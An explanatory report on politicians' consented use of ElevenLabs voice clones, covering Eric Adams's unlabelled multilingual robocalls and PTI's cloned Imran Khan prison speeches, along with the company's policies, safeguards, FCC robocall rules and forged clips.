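# Authorized political uses of ElevenLabs voices: Eric Adams, Imran Khan and Jennifer Wexton

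## How ElevenLabs clones a voice, and its rules for politicians' voices

In 2023 and 2024, three politicians addressed the public in artificial copies of their own voices, which they or their staff made with software from ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI speech tools. Eric Adams, then mayor of New York City, sent residents robocalls (automated phone calls) in languages he does not speak. Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, campaigned from prison through speeches that his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), generated in his voice. Jennifer Wexton, a US congresswoman who could no longer speak clearly because of illness, addressed the House of Representatives in a copy of her former voice.

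Eric Adams, Imran Khan and Jennifer Wexton each used a voice clone, a computer model built from recordings of a person that can speak any text in that person's voice. All three uses were authorized in the sense that the voice's owner agreed, or close representatives said the owner had. Such consent does not establish whether a use was legal, followed ElevenLabs' rules or was acceptable to listeners. ElevenLabs changed its rules substantially between the first case and the last.

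### From recordings to speech

To clone a voice, a user first collects recordings of the speaker, which can be new readings or old material such as meetings and interviews. If several people talk on one recording, software can isolate a single voice, but the separation is approximate and its flaws carry over into the clone, according to ElevenLabs' technical guide *Voice cloning*. The user then uploads the recordings to a speech model that ElevenLabs has already trained. The model picks out patterns such as timbre, cadence, accent and pronunciation, and uses them to guide new speech rather than replaying pieces of the recordings.

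The user then types a script, and text-to-speech software reads it aloud in the cloned voice. The original speaker does not need to have said any of the words. If the script is in another language, the clone speaks that language, but in this procedure someone has to supply the translation.

ElevenLabs offers two kinds of voice clone. For an Instant Voice Clone, the software leaves the model unchanged and uses a short sample as a reference each time it generates audio, so background noise in the sample affects all of the clone's output. This kind of clone is also less reliable for speech unlike the sample. If the sample is calm narration, an angry or excited passage may not sound like the same person. For a Professional Voice Clone, ElevenLabs trains the model further on the speaker's recordings. This takes longer and needs far more audio, but the voice stays more consistent across different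 styles of speaking.

The amount of audio needed to clone a voice has changed little since early 2023, when PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities* reported that a one-minute clip was enough for the quick clone. Sloof's *Discover the Versatility of ElevenLabs Voice Technology*, a user's account from around February 2024, put the best length at one to three minutes for the quick clone and ideally about three hours for the professional one. ElevenLabs' help page *Voice cloning* now recommends one to two minutes for the quick clone and 30 to 180 minutes for the professional one. The quick clone accepts as little as ten seconds, and audio beyond two or three minutes improves it very little. Training a professional clone usually takes three to six hours. A politician with a few years in office has left many hours of speech on the public record,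 so the politician's staff or an impostor could find enough audio for either clone with little difficulty.

### Which languages the software supported

In August 2023 ElevenLabs released Eleven Multilingual v2, a speech model that supported 28 languages. The company claimed that a cloned voice kept its character, including the speaker's original accent, in all of them. The languages included Spanish, Hindi and "Chinese", with no separate entry for Cantonese. The model did not support Yiddish, Haitian Creole or Urdu.

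In April 2024, the description of ElevenLabs' official code library listed 29 languages, with Russian the one addition. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that in late 2023 the model did not officially support Yiddish, Haitian Creole or Urdu, and that Cantonese was at most included under "Chinese" without being named.

This matters because Adams's office made calls in Yiddish, among other languages, according to *NYC Mayor Adams Uses AI Voice Clone for Multilingual Robocalls*, a report by the news site Voicebot, and because Khan's political language is Urdu. A model may still produce speech in a language it doesn't officially support. Everyday spoken Urdu is close to Hindi, which the model did support, and a user can respell a script in the letters of a supported language. Either method might have produced usable speech, though with no assurance of quality. On its current help page,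 ElevenLabs advises against cloning a voice in an unsupported language and calls the results unpredictable. The company's newest models cover more than 90 languages, now including Cantonese and Urdu but still not Yiddish or Haitian Creole.

### Three questions inside the word "authorized"

A person can agree to a voice clone and never see the script that it reads. For that reason "authorized" can hide three separate questions:

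- Did the speaker agree to the clone?
- Did the speaker approve these words?
- Does the audience know that the voice is synthetic?

A person can agree to have their voice cloned without approving everything the clone says. Somebody who types each sentence and plays it aloud has plainly approved the words. A mayor whose office sends out a message in a language he cannot read has to trust the translator. If the speaker is in prison, outsiders may have to rely on his visitors' word that he agreed to the clone and approved the speech.

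Disclosure here means telling the audience, in or beside the message, that AI generated the voice. It is independent of both kinds of consent. A speaker may have approved every word of a message that still leaves listeners believing he recorded it himself, and a clearly labelled clone may be one that the voice's owner never wanted. People also disagree about whether "deepfake" covers any AI-made audio or video of a real person or only fakes made without consent.

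### What the company's rules allowed

In 2023 ElevenLabs asked for consent only in some cases. Its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, told Forbes that users needed a person's "explicit consent" if the content could be "damaging or libelous" (Shrivastava, 2023, *Keep your paws off my voice*). That standard gave politicians no special protection. In January 2024, when a fake robocall in President Biden's voice reached voters in New Hampshire, the company's site still permitted clones of politicians if the result was clearly parody (Fortune, 2024, *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake*).

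ElevenLabs tightened its rules soon afterwards. In an early 2024 post, *How ElevenLabs is Preparing for Elections in 2024*, it said that political campaigning with its technology broke its terms if it involved "impersonating others, creating chatbots, or placing robocalls". The post doesn't define impersonation, so it is unclear whether the term covers a party playing its leader's cloned voice at a rally with the leader's permission.

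Shortly before the US election of November 2024, ElevenLabs described a broader ban in *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024). Users could not campaign with its tools, whether by promoting a candidate or position or by asking for votes or money. They also could not "mimic the voices of political candidates and elected government officials". The post contains no exception for officials who consent, so, read literally, the ban would have covered Wexton, who was a sitting member of Congress. Yet in the same post ElevenLabs takes credit for having "enabled lawmakers to reclaim their voices". The company probably never meant the ban to apply to politicians using their own voices, but it did not say so in the post.

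ElevenLabs did not mention authorization in its 2024 summary. The music company LANDR does in its *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services*, last updated in January 2026, which forbids users of its AI services to impersonate candidates or elected officials "regardless of whether authorization was obtained".

ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, in the version of 9 October 2026, now requires government entities to get the company's prior written approval, which covers only the services and uses the company specifies. The definition includes public authorities at every level, so a mayor's office would need approval today, and a congressional office very probably would too. A political party such as PTI would not, because it is not a government body. On campaigning, ElevenLabs' post *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), published in July and updated in October, neither repeats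 nor withdraws the 2024 ban.

ElevenLabs' general *Terms of Service (non-EEA)*, also dated 9 October 2026, are looser about whose voice a customer may use. A customer may build a model of their own voice or of one they are "authorized to share". The customer promises that the content violates nobody's rights, so the account holder is first responsible for consent.

### The safeguards, and when each arrived

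In its 2026 election post, ElevenLabs lists several technical safeguards behind these rules. Only some of them existed when the three politicians' clones were first used.

The **No Go Voices** screen compares uploaded samples with the voices of people ElevenLabs considers high-risk, and is meant to block a match. GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking* reported that the company added it in February 2024, after the fake Biden call. At first it covered only candidates for president or prime minister, starting with the United States and the United Kingdom. By autumn 2024 it covered hundreds of candidates, elected officials, other political figures and celebrities. The company now describes the protected group as public officials, candidates, celebrities and "other widely recognized figures".

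**Voice CAPTCHA** checks whether the user owns the voice. The user reads a newly generated script aloud, and the software compares that live recording with the uploaded sample. An earlier version, which used a randomly generated word, was in place by 9 October 2023, when Shrivastava described it.

ElevenLabs' pages conflict on which clones go through this check. The company's technical guide applies voice verification to both instant and professional clones. According to *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, a newer comparison by Limebear on the company's site, only professional clones require it, and users of instant clones merely confirm that they have the right and the consent to proceed. An older ElevenLabs safety page supports Limebear's version by tying Voice CAPTCHA to the company's "high-fidelity" tool. If that version is correct, instant cloning largely depends on the user's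 honesty. ElevenLabs acknowledges in the guide that even the full check can establish that the requester was present and took part, but cannot guarantee that the recording belongs to that person.

**Tracing** lets the company link a piece of audio to the account that generated it. ElevenLabs said in early 2024 that its systems had always been able to do this. Tracing helps the company find an abuser afterwards, but listeners cannot use it, and the name on an account does not establish that the person whose voice was used gave consent.

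**The public detector**, called the AI Speech Classifier, dates from June 2023. Anyone can upload a sound file and learn whether it probably came from ElevenLabs. On its older safety page, ElevenLabs reports 99% precision and 80% recall on unmodified audio, meaning that 99 of every 100 clips the detector flags came from the company, but it misses about 20 of every 100 that did. It can help only listeners who are already suspicious and have a recording to upload, and few people who answer a robocall will have one.

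**SynthID**, a Google DeepMind watermark, is the newest addition. It puts a machine-readable signal into generated audio, and a second free ElevenLabs tool, the Audio Detector, can find it. ElevenLabs wrote in 2026 that it had begun using the watermark "recently", so none of the three politicians' clones had it.

| Safeguard | Adams (calls disclosed October 2023) | Khan (first cloned speech December 2023) | Wexton (clone in use July 2024) |
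|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing to accounts | Available | Available | Available |
| Public detector | Available | Available | Available |
| Voice CAPTCHA | Available by 9 October | Available | Available |
| No Go Voices | Not yet | Not yet | Available, and growing |
| SynthID watermark | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

The entries for Adams need some caution. His calls began before he spoke about them in public, so his office may have made the clone before Voice CAPTCHA arrived.

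The safeguards cover the three questions unevenly. Voice CAPTCHA and No Go Voices both concern whether the speaker agreed to the clone. The detector and the watermark can help people who check a recording, but neither puts a notice in the message itself. No safeguard is designed to confirm that the politician approved the words. Automated moderation can catch a script that breaks the company's policies, but it cannot establish whether the politician has read it.

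### How a consenting politician gets past the screen

No-Go Voices poses a problem for authorized use because the screen reacts to whose voice it is, and a consenting senator sounds the same as a stolen recording of that senator. ElevenLabs does not explain how a consenting politician gets through. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes the screen's purpose and the penalties for misuse but mentions no exception, and neither does the 2026 election post. The directory of ElevenLabs' *Help Center* lists only that article on the subject and nothing on public figures who want to clone their own voices.

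The one outside hint about how a flagged voice might be cleared comes from Sync, a company that uses ElevenLabs' speech in its own product. Sync's *Why am I getting "The voice may violate ElevenLabs Terms of Service"* explains an error message that its customers sometimes see. ElevenLabs automatically flags certain voices, including those of public figures, and the user is told that the voice "requires verification" and advised to contact support. That wording implies that somebody can clear a flagged voice, but it's unclear what proof would be needed or whether an aide could supply it on a politician's behalf. The written approval that government bodies now need could be another way to get a voice cleared, though ElevenLabs does not connect it to the automatic flagging.

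On its help page, ElevenLabs rules out making a professional clone of another person's voice, "even with their consent". The owner has to create and verify the clone on their own account, and can then share it privately. A serving mayor could do this in a few minutes at a microphone, but a prisoner without a computer could not do it at all. Someone whose speech has changed through illness might read the lines correctly and still fail to match her old recordings. The help page directs people who fail verification to the support team, who can reset their attempts. Under the current rules, an aide acting for someone who cannot complete verification can still use the quick clone if No Go Voices does not block it, because the terms of service permit quick clones of a voice that the customer is authorized to share.

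## Eric Adams: robocalls in languages the mayor does not speak

Adams revealed his voice clone in passing at a press conference on 16 October 2023, where he and New York City's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, presented a plan for the city's use of AI and a new chatbot for small businesses. The NYC Mayor's Office published the transcript as *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). A reporter asked why the chatbot would start in English when a quarter of New Yorkers are not proficient in it. Adams replied that the city had already "started doing robocalls with my voice in many different languages". He added that people kept stopping him on the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin.

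The calls invited residents to hiring halls, where the city recruits for municipal jobs. Some advertised community events such as concerts, according to a New York Times report of 20 October 2023 by Emma Fitzsimmons and Jeffery Mays, quoted in Language Log's *More AI shenanigans*. The Forward's *NYC mayor ‘speaks’ to constituents in Yiddish* reported that Fraser led the effort, which had begun "in recent weeks". A spokesperson for the mayor confirmed that the voice came from ElevenLabs, according to BET's *New York City Mayor Eric Adams Using AI To Make Robocalls*.

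When a reporter asked how the city recorded his voice in other languages, Adams said that once someone put the script in, it could come out in any language. That description fits text-to-speech. He did not say who translated the scripts or who checked the results.

Another reporter pointed out that the calls implied Adams knew all these languages, and asked whether that troubled him. Adams called it a good question and answered that many New Yorkers "have historically been locked out." They pick up a robocall, he said, can't understand it and never learn of the hiring hall down the block. He added that speakers of Bengali, Urdu and Spanish had told him at the hiring halls they had heard the call in their own language.

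The reporter then asked Adams whether he had told listeners that he doesn't speak Mandarin. Adams said no and mocked the idea of a call opening with "Hi, this is Mayor Adams and I don't speak Mandarin". He compared the robocalls to a telephone helpline, where a caller who gets the right answer does not care whether it came from a machine or a person. He left the ethics to "the philosophical people" and said he had a city to run.

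### How many calls, and at what cost

A few days later a spokesperson gave figures to the government technology site StateScoop, which published them in StateScoop's *NYC Mayor Eric Adams using AI to make robocalls in other languages*. The city had reached almost 4 million New Yorkers by robocall since March 2022. This is the total for all of the city's robocalls, and most of those people never heard the clone. Within the total, the spokesperson listed calls in five languages other than English:

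| Language | Calls |
|---|---|
| Spanish | More than 5,000 |
| Yiddish | More than 250 |
| Mandarin | More than 160 |
| Cantonese | 89 |
| Haitian Creole | 23 |

The listed calls total a little over 5,500, or about one for every 700 people in the headline figure. That is few relative to the size of the communities concerned. More than 1.5 million New Yorkers speak Spanish at home, according to the Times. The Forward cites a 2011 survey that implies about 110,000 Hasidic residents, whose first language is Yiddish, so the city made roughly one Yiddish call for every 440 of them. It made about 160 calls in Mandarin, so Adams's remark that people stopped him about his Mandarin "all the time" is also hard to take literally.

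City officials told the Times that the robocalls had cost about $32,000. That is about $5.80 for each listed call, but the true figure could be much higher or lower. The spokesperson's count starts in March 2022, before ElevenLabs had a product on the market, so some of the Spanish calls may have used an ordinary recording. If half of them did, the cost per cloned call rises to about $10.60. Adams also mentioned calls in Bengali and Urdu, which are missing from the list, and any such calls would lower the cost per call. The officials did not say how much of the $32,000 went to software, translation and dialling.

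### Deception or access

*Eric Adams’ revelation that he uses AI to speak in Mandarin* (Izaguirre, 2023) reported that the calls carried no notice that AI had generated them or that Adams speaks only English. It also quoted Albert Fox Cahn, executive director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York watchdog group, who told the Associated Press, "The mayor is making deep fakes of himself." Cahn accused the mayor of using public money to convince New Yorkers that he speaks languages he doesn't, and described the calls as a "creepy vanity project". He agreed, though, that the city should make announcements in all of its residents' languages.

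Cahn's group also made a parody in which a cloned Adams greets New Yorkers in Klingon and an Elvish language. Cahn told the Times that it took about ten minutes and $50, using audio from the mayor's podcast and an online text-to-speech tool. Much of that time went into working out how to write the words. The parody showed how easily anyone could fake the mayor's voice. It is weaker as an argument against the robocalls, because the podcast audio would have been available without them. The calls may still have added to the risk, because a resident who has already received a genuine call from a Yiddish-speaking Adams has less reason to suspect a fake one.

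Adams defended himself again two days after the press conference. He compared AI to a knife or a gun, a tool that people could use or abuse, and said it was up to lawmakers to restrict the abuse. He also said residents had told him that the government did not speak to them in their language, and that the city had found a proper way to do so.

That is a strong argument for translated calls, but a much weaker one for cloning the mayor's voice. A staff member who speaks Mandarin could have read the message, or the city could have used a stock voice. Some of Adams's closest aides are Orthodox Jews fluent in Yiddish, and one of them could have read that version. The clone made the calls sound like the mayor, and Adams was open about wanting this. He said he was excited that Mandarin speakers could "hear their Mayor speak to them in their language". This is hard to reconcile with his helpline comparison,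 because if listeners do not care who or what is speaking, the city did not need his voice.

Some people who would hang up on a stranger might stay on the line for a familiar voice, but Adams offered only anecdotes as evidence. The calls might also have earned him political credit. The Times noted that his predecessor Bill de Blasio often spoke Spanish as mayor and that Michael Bloomberg took Spanish lessons. The Forward reported that Orthodox voting blocs had given Adams significant support in 2021, and that he had criticized the city for previously failing to communicate with Hasidic residents.

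Several readers of Language Log saw nothing wrong with the calls. One, signing as Seth, asked how they differed in principle from a recording of the mayor reading a phonetic script, the way tourists read from phrasebooks. Adams had consented, and listeners could take the call as a gesture of respect. Another reader wanted to reserve the word "deepfake" for Cahn's parody, because nobody had asked Adams's permission to make it.

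Seth's comparison is a good test because it takes away the synthetic voice and keeps the foreign language. Few people would object to a politician reading a foreign language phonetically, but listeners can usually tell from his stumbles and misplaced stress that he barely knows it. A good clone removes those clues. So the comparison shows that a politician may speak words he doesn't understand, but not that he may sound fluent in them without saying how.

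Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who works on the ethics of machine learning, objects to unlabelled synthetic voices in any language. She told NBC New York in January 2024 that elected officials should not release machine-generated content without "an explicit statement that the content is machine generated". Her objection would apply even if the clone had read an English message that Adams had approved. Cahn objects mainly to the implied claim that Adams speaks the languages, and to paying for it with taxes, so the complaint about languages would not apply to an English message.

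A one-sentence disclosure at the start of each call would have answered Stoyanovich's objection and most of Cahn's objections about deception. The harm was probably modest, since the hiring halls were real and nobody lost anything by learning of them. But if Adams's story about Mandarin is true, some residents came to believe, wrongly, that their mayor spoke it, and he clearly enjoyed telling the story.

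### The recordings

City Hall answered the charge of secrecy by arguing that the mayor had been fully transparent, because he had volunteered the information to journalists at the October press conference. A Language Log commenter similarly argued that Adams could not have meant to deceive anyone if he disclosed the use of AI. But he disclosed it to reporters, in English, after the calls had gone out, so the people the calls were meant for were the least likely to hear about it.

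City Hall was also slow to release the recordings. NBC New York asked for all the foreign-language ones, which public money had paid for, but after two months had received only the Spanish one. Adams did not respond when the station asked why the city was withholding the rest. The city released recordings in several languages only after the local news site Hell Gate threatened to sue under freedom of information law, according to Ynetnews' *Oy Vey*.

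Listeners recognized Adams's voice in the Yiddish recording, but several Yiddish speakers found it almost unintelligible. One called the AI Yiddish "absolutely bizarre". The Forward, which began as a Yiddish newspaper, joked on X that the greeting "Sholom Aleichem" had come out as "Shlooom eleikhem". These few public reactions are no substitute for a listening test, but the result is unsurprising because ElevenLabs' model did not officially support Yiddish.

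The recording weakens Adams's case more than Cahn's criticism does. Adams argued that residents needed to understand the message, but the people this call was meant for could barely follow it. A fluent aide could have caught the problem by listening once, so either nobody fluent checked the call before it went out or the city sent it anyway. The Haitian Creole calls may have had the same problem, since they were also in a language the model did not support. The Spanish calls, about nine-tenths of the listed total, were in a supported language.

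### The fake Biden call and the federal robocall rules

The fake Biden robocall of January 2024 drew far more attention than Adams's calls. A voice like the president's urged New Hampshire voters to sit out the primary and "save your vote". *‘What a bunch of malarkey’* (Swenson and Weissert, 2024) reported that the state attorney general's office was investigating. Pindrop, a voice security company, put the likelihood that the audio came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components at 99%. Unlike the Biden call, Adams's calls had the speaker's consent and a truthful message, but they apparently used the same software and also carried no label.

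The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the United States, sent a cease-and-desist letter to a company that had originated the New Hampshire calls, as Cooley's *FCC* (2024) recounts. On 8 February it released a ruling on AI voices, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The ruling was only partly a response to the fake call. The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November, and said then that voice cloning appeared to fall under existing law.

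The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC ruled that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". A caller who uses one therefore needs the prior express consent of the person called, unless the call is for an emergency or an exemption applies. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) corrected some reports that the ruling banned AI voices.

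Under this law, the relevant consent is the listener's, so Adams's agreement to the use of his own voice makes no difference. Reading the phonetic script aloud would not have helped him either, because a recording of the mayor would be a "prerecorded voice" under the same restrictions. The FCC issued its ruling four months after he revealed the calls, but presented it as confirming what the law already meant.

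The Telephone Consumer Protection Act binds "any person". In December 2020, the FCC decided in *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2020) that "person" includes counties, cities and towns but not the federal and state governments, which are sovereign. A governor's office could therefore robocall residents on official business without their consent, while the mayor of New York had to follow the same basic rules as a private caller. Those rules depend on the type of phone and the purpose of the call. The landline exemption below comes from the current federal regulations in the eCFR.

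| Cloned or recorded call from a city | Consent of the person called |
|---|---|
| To a mobile phone | Needed, unless an exemption applies |
| To a home landline, with no commercial purpose | Not needed for up to three calls in 30 days, if the city honors requests to opt out |
| Telemarketing, to either | Needed in writing |
| Emergency, to either | Not needed |

An invitation to a hiring hall is not an emergency, and it very probably has no commercial purpose, since the city is offering jobs rather than selling something. Calls to landlines would then need no consent within the limit of three. Calls to mobiles would need consent, but the FCC noted in 2020 that residents may have consented if they gave the government their number so it could contact them and have not since objected. The spokesperson's figures do not separate mobiles from landlines or show where the city got the phone numbers,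 so it is unclear whether the calls complied.

The ruling did little about disclosure. A robocall must identify at the start who is responsible for it, and a call that opens with the mayor's name and office might well meet that requirement. The caller does not have to mention AI. The FCC (2024) later proposed defining AI-generated calls and requiring callers to disclose them, along with steps to protect beneficial uses such as phone access for people with disabilities.

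### Election law and the city's own guidance

State lawmakers were concerned mainly with campaigns. When Adams revealed the calls, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, who had spoken in support of the city's AI plan at the same press conference, already had a bill to require disclosure of AI in political advertisements. It was prompted by the fear that a candidate might use AI to make an opponent appear to say something they had not said. Vanel said in Politico's *Greetings from Mayor Adams, generated by AI, in different languages* that he had not yet considered an official cloning his own voice to reach residents. He saw elections as the clear case and was still thinking through other uses.

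In 2024, New York amended its election law to require disclosure in political communications that contain deceptive AI-made media. A call about city jobs doesn't support a candidate or ask for votes, so it probably falls outside the requirement, even if it uses the voice of an official who will soon be up for re-election. The line is hard to draw because a friendly call from the mayor in a voter's own language may help him as much as an advertisement would. The case for a mandatory label would have been much stronger if the same cloned voice had asked residents to vote for Adams.

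Adams mentioned the calls while presenting a plan that committed the city to written policies on government use of AI but left open whether they should require disclosure. The city issued preliminary guidance in March 2024 and a much longer version on 30 December 2025, in the last days of Adams's term. Under the current version, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *NYC Use Guidance*, staff should "disclose when content is generated or assisted by GenAI". The guidance contains nothing specific about cloned voices or robocalls, but its definition of generative AI is broad enough to include them.

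The 2023 calls would fail that standard on disclosure. The Yiddish call would also fail on quality, since the guidance calls for subject-matter experts to review AI output where relevant. It is less certain how firmly the guidance binds staff, because it lists disclosure under "What you should do" but cybersecurity instructions under "What you must do".

It is unclear whether the city kept making cloned calls after the recordings came out. The city also has a 311 information line, which offers interpretation in more than 175 languages, according to a later release on language access from the NYC Mayor's Office. The release reported that residents used its language services in over 320,000 interactions in 2024. Those services help people who already know to contact the city, while a robocall can reach someone who has never heard of the hiring hall.

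## Imran Khan: campaign speeches from prison

Imran Khan had been in prison for four months when his party, PTI, first used his cloned voice to address an election rally. A former cricket star, he became prime minister in 2018 and lost office in a no-confidence vote in April 2022. In August 2023 a court sentenced him to three years for not declaring money from the sale of official gifts. The Islamabad High Court suspended that sentence the same month, but he stayed in jail, on trial for leaking classified documents. Khan says his opponents trumped up the charges to keep him out of the general election due on 8 February 2024. PTI could not hold public rallies, and state censors had banned him from radio and television after his arrest in May 2023 set off riots, according to DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023).

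### How PTI made the December speech

PTI held its rally online instead, as a five-hour live stream of speeches on Facebook, X and YouTube. It began on Sunday 17 December 2023 and ended early on Monday with four minutes in Khan's cloned voice. Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023) gives the party's account of how it made the speech:

1. Khan sent a shorthand script out of prison through his lawyers.
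2. Someone expanded it into a full speech in his rhetorical style.
3. The team turned the text into audio with ElevenLabs' voice-cloning tool.
4. They laid the audio over old footage and still images of Khan, with genuine clips from his earlier speeches at the beginning and end.
5. They added a caption that appeared at intervals: "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes".

Jibran Ilyas, PTI's US-based social media chief, posted the clip on X. In the post, which appears in Deccan Herald's *Jailed Pak ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI-crafted speech to call for votes*, he thanked a Dr Asma for staying up 36 hours to finish the speech, Nausheen for translations and "Intazar Bhai" for getting the notes from Khan. Ilyas did not say what Nausheen translated, which could have been subtitles or part of the script.

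The speech opened by praising the social media team's "historic attempt" and assuring listeners that Khan's determination was strong. It then accused unnamed opponents of kidnapping PTI members and harassing their families, and urged people to vote. A business manager in Lahore told the news agency AFP that the result "wasn't very convincing" and that the grammar was strange. Odd grammar would have come from whoever wrote up the script, though some of it may have been mispronunciation, since the model did not officially support Urdu. Another listener, a media worker, approved of PTI using new tools.

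Azhar Mashwani, who represented Khan on social media matters, called the voice a "60 to 65 per cent match" and told Dawn that this "made people believe that Mr Khan actually delivered the speech". The speech's caption was meant to prevent that belief, but anyone who only listened or saw a short excerpt could have missed it, and the genuine clip at the start would have encouraged the mistake. PTI's viewers still got much clearer notice than the New Yorkers who answered Adams's calls.

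The size of the audience is uncertain. PTI claimed six million viewers, according to Samaa TV, while AFP reported more than 4.5 million. Aaj News' *AI used for Imran Khan's address in PTI virtual rally* (2023) cites a Reuters report of 1.4 million views on YouTube and tens of thousands of live viewers elsewhere, and also reports accusations that PTI had used bots to inflate attendance. Azim Chaudhry, a political analyst in Islamabad, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that barely 20 million people in Pakistan used social media. If he was right, PTI's figure would be nearly a third of them, on a night when the platforms were hard to reach.

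NetBlocks, which monitors internet access worldwide, recorded seven hours of restrictions on social media starting late Sunday. It called them "consistent with previous instances of internet censorship" aimed at Khan. Pakistan's telecom regulator said it was investigating complaints but that access appeared normal overall. The News' *Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* reports that some users got normal speeds once they turned on a VPN, which can route traffic around local blocks. That would suggest deliberate filtering more than a technical fault.

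It was also unclear whether the speech was legal. Chaudhry told the Associated Press that a convicted person may not address such rallies "directly or indirectly". If Chaudhry is right about the law, a clone reading a prisoner's notes would seem to be an indirect address.

### Who wrote and approved the words

Reporters can ask a free politician whether a cloned speech is really his. Khan had almost no contact with the outside world, so the speech was only as authentic as the chain of people between his cell and the software. The published accounts of that chain differ:

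- **Others wrote it from his notes.** AFP's report does not say who expanded the shorthand script. DW says that the lawyers did.
- **Khan approved a written version.** Party officials said this, according to Deccan Herald.
- **Khan wrote it and his lawyers approved it.** Samaa TV attributes this version to the BBC.
- **Khan wrote it.** The Associated Press reported this without mentioning notes or approval.

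If Khan approved the full script, he endorsed every sentence, but if his lawyers expanded his notes and approved the result themselves, he may never have seen the speech released in his voice. The accounts also seem to come from PTI or people close to it, so they don't independently confirm one another. The caption's wording, "based on his notes," was more careful than most of the press coverage because it left open whether Khan wrote or approved the speech.

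Even the source of the opening compliment to the social media team is unclear. If Khan put it in his notes, he knew about the plan and presumably agreed to the clone, but the team may have added it and used his voice to praise itself.

Three weeks later, a dispute arose over whether AI had written an essay published under Khan's name in The Economist. In it, he predicted that the election, if it happened at all, would be a farce. On 8 January 2024, Khan confirmed the essay's contents to journalists allowed into the prison to cover his trials, but said he had only dictated points, which AI then put into words, Dawn reported. Sources close to him, however, told the paper that he had shared the facts with visitors, who may have passed them to someone at the magazine. The next day, PTI insisted that Khan was the author and that nobody had used AI, according to Asia News Network's *Article published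 in The Economist authored by Imran, not compiled using AI* (2024).

Usama Khilji, a digital rights expert, thought the essay's substance mattered more than whether Khan, an aide or an AI tool had worded it. That is reasonable when the named author can confirm the contents, as Khan did. Khan is not known to have confirmed the December speech. He could have disowned it when he met those journalists, but he is not reported to have done so. His silence is some evidence that he accepted the clone, but little evidence that he approved any particular sentence.

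### A forged speech and an approved one in the same week

On the evening of 7 February 2024, the day before the vote, an audio clip spread on X in which a voice like Khan's called on PTI to boycott the election. The party's official X account quickly called the audio fake and accused the "controlled media" of spreading it. Zulfi Bukhari, a PTI leader, said the party had always intended to contest the election, according to Logically Facts' *Imran Khan's PTI to boycott polls* (2024).

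Logically Facts, a fact-checking organization, also asked two sets of experts to examine the clip. Tanmay Srivastava, who works in audio forensics, found a monotone delivery, mechanical-sounding "s" and "t" sounds, and white noise apparently added to make the recording seem real. A team at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur ran the clip through four detection models. Two gave confidence scores above 0.9 that it was artificial, and a third gave the maximum of 1. BOOM's *AI Voice Clone Of Imran Khan Falsely Claims He Is Boycotting Polls* (2024) also concluded that the clip came from a voice-cloning tool, and the Pakistani site Soch Fact Check called it "likely AI-generated".

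Another forgery, a doctored video that began circulating the same day, showed a PTI candidate, Muhammad Basharat Raja, withdrawing from the race. The caption said he was doing so on Khan's instructions, but Soch Fact Check found that in the original video he was asking people to vote for him.

The experts showed that the boycott audio was synthetic, but this could not establish whether Khan or his party had approved the message. PTI had been releasing synthetic Khan speeches since December. Those speeches would fail the same tests, and listeners had described them as stilted too. Tracing a clip to ElevenLabs would not have helped much either, since the party and a forger could both be customers.

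PTI's denial exposed the boycott call as a forgery. In practice, supporters had to judge a recording by the account that published it rather than by the voice. This worked fairly well for the boycott call, because the party could respond at once and the message contradicted its previous statements. A subtler fake, such as a call to support a different candidate in one district, would be harder to catch, as would one released during a night of internet restrictions, when voters could not easily reach the party's accounts. The caption also offers little protection, because a forger can copy it.

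PTI released another cloned speech the day after the vote. Candidates aligned with the party were winning the most seats, a surprise given that the party had been largely shut out of the election. In a video of about a minute, Khan's cloned voice told supporters that their turnout had "stunned everybody" and rejected his rival Nawaz Sharif's claim of victory, according to The New York Times' *Imran Khan's 'Victory Speech' From Jail Shows A.I.'s Peril and Promise* (2024). The video carried a disclaimer about AI, and the post described the speech as "produced by artificial intelligence", as translated in DailyAI's *Ex-Pakistan Prime Minister Imran Khan declares election victory in AI form* (2024).

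The speech was clearly labeled, but its authorship is more doubtful than that of the December speech because it responded to the turnout and to Sharif's claim within about a day. Khan could have supplied those points only if he heard the news in prison and got notes out through a visitor almost immediately. He may have done so, or his team may have written the reaction themselves, perhaps from notes he had prepared before the vote.

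The speech's claim of a "two-thirds majority" was also disputed. *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now* (Sloan, 2024) reported that Khan's party had won the most seats but no majority. The true result was politically contested, and Khan may well have wanted to make the claim, but it was a serious one to make in the voice of a man who could not answer questions about it.

### Messages from prison since the election

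It is unclear whether PTI kept using the cloned voice in 2025 and 2026, or what Khan thinks of it. Messages in his name have continued, as have arguments about who writes them. He has no internet access in jail, and someone else runs his X account, according to Dawn's *State minister says probe underway into who operates Imran Khan's X account*. The News reported that when cybercrime investigators visited him in prison, he refused to name the people who run his accounts, saying this would endanger their lives. In January 2026 the investigators told the Islamabad High Court that he was still not cooperating, according to Mahmood (2026).

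Khan has a serious reason for secrecy, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the chain between him and the published speeches. Supporters who rely on his official account to identify real speeches are trusting people whose names they do not know.

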